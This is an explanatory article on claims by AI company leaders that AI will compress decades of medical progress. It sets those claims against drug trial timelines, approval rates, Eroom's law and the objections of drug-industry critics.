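# Forecasts that AI will compress decades of scientific progress

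## How a discovery becomes a treatment

Several leaders of artificial intelligence companies predict that AI will soon do decades of science in a few years, and most of them expect medicine to benefit first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AI might help to cure all disease "within the next decade or so". Dattani and Trefethen used his remark as the opening question for an episode of *Hard Drugs*, their podcast on medical innovation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress to happen in five or ten. Critics, many of whom work in biology or drug development, reply that experiments, trials, regulators and health systems set the pace, and that a lack of intelligence is rarely the limit. Much of the dispute is about what happens between a laboratory finding and a treated patient.

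### From finding to candidate

The textbook route starts with a basic finding about how the body or a disease works. Researchers use the finding to identify a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug should act on. They then look for a compound that acts on the target and refine it until they have a candidate, meaning a compound worth testing in people.

Real drugs often take a messier route. Xanomeline–trospium, a schizophrenia drug that US regulators approved in 2024, targets muscarinic receptors, a family of proteins on nerve cells. According to Dattani and Trefethen, researchers first tried xanomeline in the 1990s against Alzheimer's disease. It did little for patients' cognitive decline but seemed to reduce their hallucinations. It also made people vomit, because the gut has muscarinic receptors too, and its developers shelved it. Others later paired it with trospium,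 which keeps xanomeline from acting on the receptors outside the brain, and the combination worked. They did this without a full theory of schizophrenia. Tu Youyou found the malaria drug artemisinin with even less theory, by searching more than 2,000 traditional recipes and testing the most promising.

Estimates of how long the search takes depend on the starting point. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual time from discovery to a candidate ready for animal safety tests at five to six years or more. The industry survey used in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives two and a half to four years, measured from the start of a company's project, when the company has often already picked its target.

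### The trials, and how many drugs survive them

Before testing a candidate drug in people, the developer runs preclinical tests in cells and animals to learn about dose and toxicity. The developer then applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review the plan for human trials. These trials have three phases, described in the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, to find out how much the body tolerates. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred patients to look for side effects and signs of benefit, but is too small to prove that the drug helps. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients to establish whether the drug helps and to detect rarer harms. A developer normally needs two large controlled trials before asking for approval, and further safety studies, known as Phase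 4, may follow approval.

According to the FDA, a single study lasts several months in Phase 1, up to two years in Phase 2 and one to four years in Phase 3. Most drugs go through two or three trials in each phase, so a whole phase takes longer than a single study. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses trial contracts, FDA records and published studies covering 2000 to 2018 to estimate the time, cost and pass rate of every stage. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives newer pass rates, for 2014 to 2023, based on the commercial database of its subsidiary Citeline.

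| Stage | Main purpose | Months until the next stage starts | Cash cost for one successful drug | Pass rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Pass rate, Norstella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical tests | Dose and toxicity in animals | 31 | $11.8m | 68% | – |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose in people | 17 | $7.1m | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Signs of benefit, side effects | 27 | $21.0m | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Proof of benefit in large groups | 26 | $89.3m | 66% | 55% |
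| FDA review | Decision on approval | 16 | $2.6m | 88% | 92% |

A new candidate's chance of approval is the product of the pass rates at each stage. The newer figures give 0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92, or 0.067. Of a hundred candidates that enter Phase 1, 47 go on to Phase 2, 13 reach Phase 3, seven get as far as an application and six or seven win approval. The older figures are higher, at one in eight from the start of Phase 1 and 8.5% from the start of animal tests. The chance also varies a good deal by field of medicine. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at 17.8% for blood disorders and 4.1% for cancer, counting from the animal stage.

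The FDA's guide gives pass rates of about 70% for Phase 1 and 33% for Phase 2, which are similar to these numbers, but only 25 to 30% for Phase 3, around half the rate in the industry data. The guide does not state a source or period for its figures. All three percentages may refer to the original hundred drugs, of which 70 survive Phase 1, 33 survive Phase 2 and 25 to 30 survive Phase 3. The Phase 3 pass rate would then be above 75%, which is high but conceivable for an earlier era. This is a guess, and the guide's wording, that these shares "move to the next phase", does not support it. Published rates also differ because some analysts count drugs while others count each pairing of a drug with a disease, and because they cover different companies and years. Most datasets also count a sound drug as a failure if its company dropped it because a rival had a similar drug first.

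The chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will eventually be approved has fallen across successive editions of the Citeline analysis, from 10.4% to 9.6%, then 7.9% (the often-quoted figure for 2011 to 2020) and now 6.7%, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The steepest drop came in Phase 1 itself, where more than 75% of drugs passed in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% do now. Norstella attributes part of the fall to companies using early biological measurements to abandon weak drugs sooner, and part to harder diseases and crowded markets. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies now pass Phase 1 more often than their peers, though rates across the industry have not changed.

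High failure rates are not new. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 synthesis of 25 publications, traces the failure rate of drugs entering human trials back to 1963, and a follow-up by the same team, *Six decades of evidence*, puts it at roughly 80 to 91% throughout. Biological causes account for about 77% of the failures for which companies gave a reason. The team wants better alternatives to animal testing and wrote the follow-up to answer a critic who doubts that animal models are the root cause of the failures. Still, results in animals are a poor guide to what will reach patients. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 5% of therapies tested in animals ever gained approval for people. The 68% in the table is probably so much higher because it covers compounds that companies already intended to take into trials, whereas academic laboratories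 publish animal studies of a much wider range of therapies.

Failure also explains why estimates of a drug's cost vary so much. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that one successful drug costs $172.7 million in cash, including Phase 4. Adding the cost of failed drugs raises the total to $515.8 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the wait raises it to $879.3 million. The preclinical stage accounts for 7% of the cash cost but 40% of the full cost, because a company pays for early work on many drugs that fail, and pays years before any revenue arrives. Savings in the early stages are therefore worth more than the table suggests.

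The months in the table add up to almost ten years from the first animal tests to approval, including a little over seven after Phase 1 begins. Recent programmes have been slower. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to figures from the data company IQVIA in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Part of the gap arises because Sertkaya and colleagues assume that phases overlap, while IQVIA finds idle time between trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these intervals grew by three months in 2025. Enrolment also lengthened within a year, from 14.9 months to 16.3. FDA review takes 9.9 months, down from 26.6 in 1992, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a paper that makes the company's case for AI in the life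 sciences.

### Eroom's law

Better research tools were not enough to speed up medicine in the decades after 1950. DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper, chemists learned to make and screen compounds in bulk, and computers took over much of the design work, but the drug industry became steadily worse at turning money into medicines. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending "has halved roughly every 9 years since 1950", as quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law, the observation that computer chips keep improving, spelled backwards. It means that the cost of each new drug doubles about every nine years, or between six and seven times in sixty years. In *Eroom's Law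 and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell puts the total fall in drugs approved per dollar from 1950 to 2010 at about a hundredfold, after inflation.

The number of approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year while spending climbed. Scannell's explanation is that good drugs lose their patents and become cheap generics, which now fill over 90% of US prescriptions, and any new drug for the same condition has to beat them. Companies therefore move towards diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's and many cancers that have spread. Laboratory models of those diseases have low predictive validity, meaning that results in a cell, an animal or a computer are poor predictors of what a treatment will do in patients. Good models, such as animal models of bacterial infection or high blood pressure, led to good drugs, which then removed the commercial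 reason to keep using the models. Scannell argues that improving predictive validity generally matters more than being able to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates.

Scannell's account suggests that AI would help more by predicting which candidates will work in people than by producing more of them. Candidates were already getting cheaper to produce while the industry's output per dollar fell sharply. In Scannell's view, the difficulty of predicting which ones will work is what has held the industry back.

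The decline stopped around 2010. Annual US approvals have roughly doubled since, and Scannell credits much of the improvement to genetics, which made it easier to match drugs to rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. But each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, and costs have kept rising. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the largest companies' average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. At that rate, costs double in about thirteen years, compared with nine under Eroom's law. Returns on research at those companies recovered from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025, but without the new obesity and diabetes drugs the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, concludes that a lasting turnaround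 "remains elusive".

### Faster research, more treatments, less disease

Forecasts about AI and medicine often fail to distinguish the claims that research will go faster, that more treatments will be approved, and that people will be less ill. Eroom's law is the usual example of faster research without more approvals. Sequencing the first human genome cost roughly $3 billion and sequencing one now costs a few hundred dollars, but finding drugs did not become easier to the same degree.

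OpenAI puts the full path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. If AI eliminated the time spent searching for a candidate and changed nothing else, the roughly ten years from animal tests onwards would remain, and patients would get each drug two to five years sooner. If AI instead shortened no step but doubled the Phase 2 pass rate from 28% to 56%, and later pass rates stayed the same, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many approved drugs. Better selection can therefore matter more than speed, and a forecast that covers only speed omits what may be AI's best route to more medicines.

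More approvals do not guarantee better health either. Most new drugs offer marginal gains, as Scannell notes, while a few, such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, change billions of lives. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* covers 190 drugs from 2004 to 2011, of which just under half reached the top 3,000 by sales in their first decade. Sales are a crude measure, because a drug for a rare disease can sell little and still matter greatly to its patients, but a drug that hardly anyone uses cannot do much to reduce the overall burden of disease. That burden also depends on manufacturing, price, diagnosis and access to a doctor, all of which can improve without new drugs. Trefethen is especially hopeful about finding new uses for old drugs, because many of them are already cheap to make. Healthy years of life would be the natural measure of progress, but nobody can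 measure a new drug's contribution to them very precisely, so most of the evidence concerns research speed and approvals.

### The kinds of AI involved

"AI" covers several things in this debate, including specialised models that do one task. The best known of these is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind has released more than 200 million such predictions, and OpenAI says the wait for a structure has shrunk from months to minutes. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a compound that fits it, but the chemist can't tell from the shape whether blocking that protein will make a patient better.

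General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, read papers, write code, analyse data and draft documents. OpenAI counts about 200,000 people a week who use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, and roughly three-quarters of them use it to find and compare literature. These models can help at any stage of developing a treatment that involves reading and writing, including the paperwork for a clinical trial.

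Agents are systems, usually built around a language model, that plan a piece of work and use tools to carry it out over many steps with little supervision. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe one called BioResearcher, whose developers reported that it completed a full cycle of computational research, from literature search to finished analysis, in about eight hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people. An agent that also controls laboratory robots forms a self-driving laboratory, which can run physical experiments around the clock, though the cells in them still grow at their own rate. The boldest forecasts are about huge numbers of such agents, far more capable than today's, so AlphaFold's record is only indirect evidence for those forecasts.

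## What AI leaders have predicted, and who disputes it

AI leaders have made different predictions about disease, with different dates, and the earliest was the most careful. People often quote these predictions as if they were all one claim, that AI will cure everything in ten years.

### The predictions in order

The most detailed forecast comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. It depends on the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system could work alone for days or weeks, direct experiments through a computer, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei expects that once it exists, it will "compress the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the compressed 21st century.

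The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, the period would end between 2031 and 2036.

He thought it possible to cut both new cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult cancers would remain. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. Most mental illness could "probably be cured", he wrote, but he was less sure about conditions that may come from the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy. For other conditions, including heart disease, diabetes and autoimmune disease, he predicted only improved treatment. He also predicted reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He said that he had no rigorous method for drawing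 up his list of predictions and that it would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

Hassabis made his best-known prediction in April 2025, when an interviewer on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether AI could lead to the end of all disease. "I think that's within reach," he replied, according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." He hedged the timing but named no condition. He reasoned that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the time to months or even weeks. But a drug designed in weeks would still need almost ten years of testing and review.

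Hassabis gave no target date in his later statements. At Google's I/O conference in May 2026, he spoke of "one day solving all disease". In August he announced that he would spend more time with Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he founded, and Reece, in *Cure all disease*, quotes him as wanting AI to "help finally cure diseases like cancer". Hassabis has used both "solve" and "cure", so his choice of verb may not mean much, though "solve" is the looser word. A scientist might call a disease solved once its cause is clear and a promising molecule exists, years before any patient recovers.

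Amodei also said on *60 Minutes* that AI working with leading scientists could speed up medical progress tenfold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026). He said it might help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and even double the human lifespan. The same article reports a slower forecast from Rene Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, who thinks AI may help defeat cancer within the lifetime of people now living.

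Sam Altman of OpenAI has made vaguer predictions. In a clip played in *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode critical of such promises, he says OpenAI is building "tools that one day can help us make new discoveries" and address challenges like "climate change and curing cancer". The episode plays similar clips of Amodei and Hassabis. In these clips, all three describe AI as helping to find cures, but none gives a deadline.

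In August 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. Mion (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, that Amodei still expected AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years.

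Amodei made the boldest version of the forecast on 10 November, in the video with which Anthropic began marketing its shares. He named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, and said he thought it would take under ten years for them to become "relics of the past". He also said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors. They wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", and gave no date. They listed cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, but not mental illness.

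Nine days later, when the shares began trading, Amodei made a prediction closer to the essay's. He said that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could bring a century of scientific and medical progress in ten years. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* adds that he warned of misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control.

### How the claims differ

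| Statement | What AI would do | Which diseases | Condition | Deadline | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay, October 2024 | Prevent, cure or treat better, depending on the disease | Most | Powerful AI exists | 5–10 years after it arrives | Most cancer remains after ten years of powerful AI |
| Hassabis, *60 Minutes*, April 2025 | End them | All | None | "Maybe" 2035 "or so" | Common diseases persist well after 2035 |
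| Hassabis, Google I/O, May 2026 | Solve them | All | None | "One day" | Nothing, by any given date |
| Amodei, share-sale video, November 2026 | Make them "relics of the past" | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | None in that sentence | Before November 2036 | Any of the four is still common in late 2036 |
| Amodei, first day of trading, November 2026 | Bring a century of progress | Medicine in general | AI is powerful enough and works with people | Ten years | Hard to say: nobody will see the century without AI |
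| Altman, undated clip | Help with "curing cancer" | Cancer | None | "One day" | Nothing, by any given date |

The sentence in the video leaves out the condition in Amodei's essay. "If we do this right" is close to it, but he said that about the age of miracles, not the four diseases, and it refers to handling AI well rather than to how capable AI is. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) also notes that the essay's timeline was conditional and that its goals for the four diseases differed.

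The omission makes little difference if powerful AI arrives in 2026, because the predictions in the essay and the video would then both end in 2036. Amodei may have left out the condition because he believes it is about to be met. But the condition also made the forecast harder to disprove. If powerful AI arrived only in 2035, the essay's prediction could not fail until 2045, while the video's would fail in 2036 if the predicted progress had not happened. The essay also gives no test for deciding when powerful AI has arrived, so people could argue for years about whether the ten-year period had begun. The video's prediction is better in that respect because anyone can check it.

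The goals also grew, most clearly for heart disease. In 2024 Amodei promised improved treatment for it, and in 2026 he promised that it would disappear. Preventing new cases of Alzheimer's would not make the disease a relic within ten years if the people who already have it can't recover. Amodei had already imagined disease as a relic in the essay, where he hoped that, in the best case, today's children would grow up to hear of it as people now hear of scurvy or smallpox. In the video he presented that outcome as his forecast.

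Amodei's wording on the first day of trading suggests that he has not given up the condition, and it would be unfair to hold a spoken sentence to the standard of a long essay. But he addressed the unconditional sentence to people deciding whether to buy shares, and that version spread. One post of the clip on X had 2.45 million views within two days.

### Who disputes the deadline

Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach responded to the video by saying it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years, Constantin reports. Professional drug developers also objected, and Marcus (2026) collected many of their posts in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI companies and his commentary is scathing, but he quotes the posts verbatim.

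Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that success on this schedule would be amazing but was "not likely", because the "map of biology is still largely a blank page" and randomized trials in people are the slowest part of the work. He expects AI to bring steady, incremental progress. Eric Topol, a medical researcher who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, wrote that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible". Rich Law estimated that existing data cover less than 1% of biology and expected AI to yield a few better drugs slightly faster. Rod Wong, a physician who expects AI to shorten timelines a great deal, pointed to steps that developers must still complete, such as mouse experiments and talks with the FDA.

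Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer-drug company, made the most direct point about timing, which is that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s. At the current pace of trials, a cure would have to be in trials already, or enter them almost immediately, to reach patients before November 2036. Kirchuk thinks a realistic goal is instead to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, as HIV now is for many people. That would be an enormous improvement, but it would not fulfill the prediction in the video.

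The most detailed objection came from Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board. In a November interview described in 赵 (2026), *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期*, he said that technology companies approach medicine as an engineering problem, although he estimates that people understand only about 5% of what goes on in the human body. He argued that AI models learn and predict much better in code and language because people understand those far better. Neither his 5% nor Law's 1% is a measurement, and nobody knows how much there is to understand in total. Both men mean that most of biology is still unknown, and few biologists would disagree.

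Novartis already finds that AI can save up to two of the four years that early discovery takes. Narasimhan expects that within ten years the average time to develop a drug will fall from 12 years to eight. He also hopes that the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. If both happened, companies would get 50% more successful drugs from the same number of candidates, each four years sooner. That would be a remarkable improvement for an industry whose success rates have been falling, but it is far less than ten times the progress.

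None of these critics thinks AI is useless in medicine, but they disagree with Amodei about how much it can speed up progress and how soon. Their objections also fit the video better than the essay, because several of them are thinking of AI as a tool for today's researchers, whereas the essay describes millions of artificial researchers who would gather the missing knowledge themselves. Zhao reports that Narasimhan sees the disagreement in much this way, as one about how long it will take to close the gap in knowledge. Narasimhan said regulators might relax their demands if researchers could show that they can confidently predict a drug's behaviour in people. Until then, he said, companies will still have to test compounds in animals and then in humans.

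### Commercial interest

Amodei raised the question of self-interest before his critics did. He wrote in 2024 that AI companies can "come off like propagandists" when they talk about the benefits of AI, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one owns. Two years later he made his strongest prediction in a sales video. Anthropic now also has a direct stake in medicine, since it is buying small biotechnology companies and building laboratories for its own drug programme. Hassabis's Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026. Investors who believe cures are close will pay more for shares in either company.

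This is a good reason to check the two men's claims, but it does not make them wrong. Amodei published his forecast two years before the share sale, so the sale cannot have prompted it, though Anthropic needed private investors then too. He also has a personal motive. At the company's stock-market debut, he talked about his father, for whom a medical breakthrough came too late (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). He could be sincere and still too optimistic about trial timelines, since grief can bias a forecast just as money can.

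The critics have interests of their own. Novartis and Eli Lilly sell medicines that many new cures would replace, and their experience in running large trials is worth more while trials stay long and expensive. Their chief executives also have reason to assure shareholders that newcomers will not overtake the companies soon. But both companies would profit from faster discovery, and Novartis works with Isomorphic. Narasimhan's interests are the most mixed. As a director of Anthropic, he had good reason to keep quiet about its chief executive's forecast, but he contradicted it in public, which gives his objection some extra weight.

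Several of the posts that Marcus collected compare Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom a US jury convicted of defrauding investors. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked what the difference was, since both say that a technology "can" do something when they mean that it may one day be possible. Holmes misled investors about what her company's machines could already do, which anyone with access to the machines could have checked at the time. Amodei is predicting what a future technology will do, and that is not fraud if he believes it, even if he turns out to be badly wrong.

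## The argument for a tenfold speed-up

*Machines of Loving Grace* gives reasons for its forecast, which the later interviews and videos mostly leave out. Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, starts from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei similarly asks how much more researchers would get done if they had more intelligence and the same amount of everything else. He calls these gains the marginal returns to intelligence, and he thinks they are high in biology.

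### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is one input to research among several, so adding more of it helps only where another input is not already the limit.
2. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of the rest follows from these discoveries.
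3. Very few researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly and often on small budgets. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or money.
4. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier than they did.
5. Most of them do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.
6. Powerful AI would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out.

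If all this is true, a huge number of very capable AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. The premises are reasons to expect a large speed-up, but not specifically a tenfold one.

He also names five limits on what intelligence can do. The first is the speed of the outside world, since intelligence doesn't make cells or animals grow faster. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody could predict them much better than people do now. Fourth, humans impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trial rules. The fifth is physical law, the only limit he treats as absolute. He expects AI to get around some of the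 others in time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests in cell cultures or by building instruments that collect the missing data. The limits would therefore hold AI back a great deal at first and less later.

These limits are why Amodei accepts a century of progress in ten years but is "very skeptical" of a century in one. If a discovery takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the results of the one before, it will take two and a half years however good the planning. Ten years leave room for four such discoveries in a row, and for any number side by side, but one year is too short for even the first. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though he admits it may sound absurd. In his view, working in parallel can multiply the amount of progress almost without limit, but it can't shorten a series of experiments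 that depend on one another.

### Whether the rest follows

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the rest of biology follows from a few big discoveries. Suppose these discoveries account for half of all progress and AI makes them ten times as fast, while the other half continues at today's pace. If the two halves add up, progress speeds up 5.5 times. If the other half is work that must be finished before a discovery is useful, the speed-up is less than twofold.

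Genome sequencing is on Amodei's list of major discoveries, but Eroom's law held until about 2010, years after the first human genome was sequenced. A similar delay would use up most of the 5 to 10 years in his forecast.

### The CRISPR delay

Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists now use to edit genes. He describes it as a part of the bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, and says it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it for editing. But in the 1980s nobody knew that it had anything to do with immunity. Yoshizumi Ishino came across it in 1987 while studying a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. He found a short DNA sequence repeated several times, with unrelated stretches, now called spacers, between the repeats. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*,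 write that it was "hardly possible to predict" what the repeats did, because researchers had too few other sequences to compare them with. Reading that one region took several months, compared with a day now.

Bacteria copy CRISPR spacers from viruses that attack them and use them to recognise the same viruses again. To discover this, a researcher needed the DNA sequences of both a spacer and the matching virus. *The Heroes of CRISPR* (Lander, 2016) describes how the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica searched the DNA databases for matches to the spacers and found none. In August 2003, when the databases had grown, he tried again and checked 4,500 spacers in a week. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA connected with the same microbe. Two French groups soon reached similar conclusions independently, which suggests that the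 larger databases had made the discovery possible for any specialist who looked.

Mojica found his match 16 years into the 26 between Ishino's paper and the first edits of human cells in 2013. Better thinking might have saved some of those 16 years. Someone who guessed in the 1990s that the spacers came from viruses could have checked by sequencing likely viruses, though sequencing was slow then.

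The last ten of the 26 years fit Amodei's argument better. Four journals turned Mojica's paper down, and it took 18 months to appear. Researchers proved CRISPR's immune function in 2007, using bacteria from the dairy industry, but it was another six years before anyone used the system to edit human cells. Much of that time went into laboratory work on how it cuts DNA. A genius could have planned that work better but could not have skipped it. More intelligence could perhaps have shortened those ten years considerably, but it could have shortened the first 16 much less.

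CRISPR also counts against the premise that the major discoveries are mostly independent, because it depended on genome sequencing, another item on Amodei's list. One such dependency does not refute his claim, which is only that "many, perhaps most" of the discoveries are independent, but he does not say how many are.

Lander headed the Broad Institute, which had its own claim to the editing step, and the blog post *A Whig History of CRISPR* asks whether he wrote his history in his own interest. This possible bias matters less for the early years, because Ishino and colleagues also blame the lack of sequence data.

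### Skill, money and position

Scientists who make several major discoveries may be unusually skilled, or their first success may have brought them money, good students and the attention of journal editors, all of which make a second success more likely. Repeated success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the most talented scientists tend to end up with the most resources. A better test would compare equally able scientists with different funding, but Amodei cites no such comparison.

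Most of the people who worked out what CRISPR does were not famous serial discoverers. Mojica's university gave him hardly any money or laboratory space, so he turned to searching databases. Gilles Vergnaud, who led one of the French groups, traced germs for the defence ministry and had access to 61 plague samples from an outbreak in Vietnam. Philippe Horvath worked for a maker of dairy cultures that, according to Explore Biology's *CRISPR Cas*, had a large stock of sequences from yoghurt bacteria and the viruses that infect them. These cases support Amodei's claim that a major discovery doesn't need a huge budget. But Vergnaud and Horvath also had unusual material to work on, which AI would not get through intelligence alone. Looking back at successes also makes cheap projects seem better than they are, since few people write histories of the ones that failed.

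Mojica's trouble with journals and the long neglect of mRNA vaccines, which Amodei also mentions, were both failures to recognise an existing good idea. More researchers would make this problem worse unless people also got better at choosing between ideas. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) expects that choice to become one of the main limits on science once ideas are easy to produce. AI could also help with choosing, as DeBardeleben accepts, but it cannot use reasoning to replace a measurement that nobody has made.

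### Harder ideas and narrower experts

The number of researchers has grown for decades, which provides some evidence of what adding more achieves. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising and progress per researcher was falling everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to an early version of the paper quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2018).

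If research productivity in biology declined at that rate, a century of steady progress would require research effort to double almost eight times, to about 200 times today's level. Fitting the century into ten years multiplies this by ten, so by the end AI would have to supply about 2,000 times today's effort. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty counts about half a million life scientists in the United States. Ten million copies of powerful AI, running at the top speed Amodei imagines, would equal about 2,000 times that workforce.

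This comparison is crude because it treats AI as no more capable than a human scientist and ignores duplicated effort among people working in parallel. Economists often allow for duplication by assuming that doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does. Falling productivity does not rule out the forecast, but it does mean that AI needs most of its advantage in numbers just to keep progress at ten times the present rate.

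Economists also disagree about why research productivity is falling. *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares science to a car that burns more and more fuel for the same acceleration. Ideas may be getting harder to find, like a road getting steeper, or scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money, like an engine wearing out.

The burden of knowledge, the explanation that the post disputes, would help Amodei's case. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) argued that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to study for longer and specialise more narrowly. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, he presented evidence that papers have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s.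 An AI that has read the whole literature has much less need to specialise. Amodei thinks scientists could make hundreds of discoveries if they were better at connecting what is already known, and he may well be right if the burden of knowledge is the problem.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The speed-up also depends on how far additional thinking can make up for a shortage of other inputs. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Planes and pilots, for example, have an elasticity close to zero. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, however much of the other is added.

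Suppose research consists of thinking and experiments in equal parts. Both start at 1, and so does the rate of progress. AI then multiplies the thinking but leaves the experiments unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
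| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (useless without each other) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pure mathematics largely avoids the problem because, unlike biology, it needs no experiments and a computer can check many of the proofs. DeBardeleben reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 372 groups of results after giving a model about 4,000 open problems.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) tries to quantify Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence, and most of his examples use an elasticity of 0.5. He takes this figure from his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which measured how different people's abilities combine in joint work. Applying it to AI and laboratory equipment is therefore an extrapolation. Jones also points out that microscopes, telescopes and statistical software far exceed human ability at central research tasks,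 but no field has sped up in proportion. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* similarly notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

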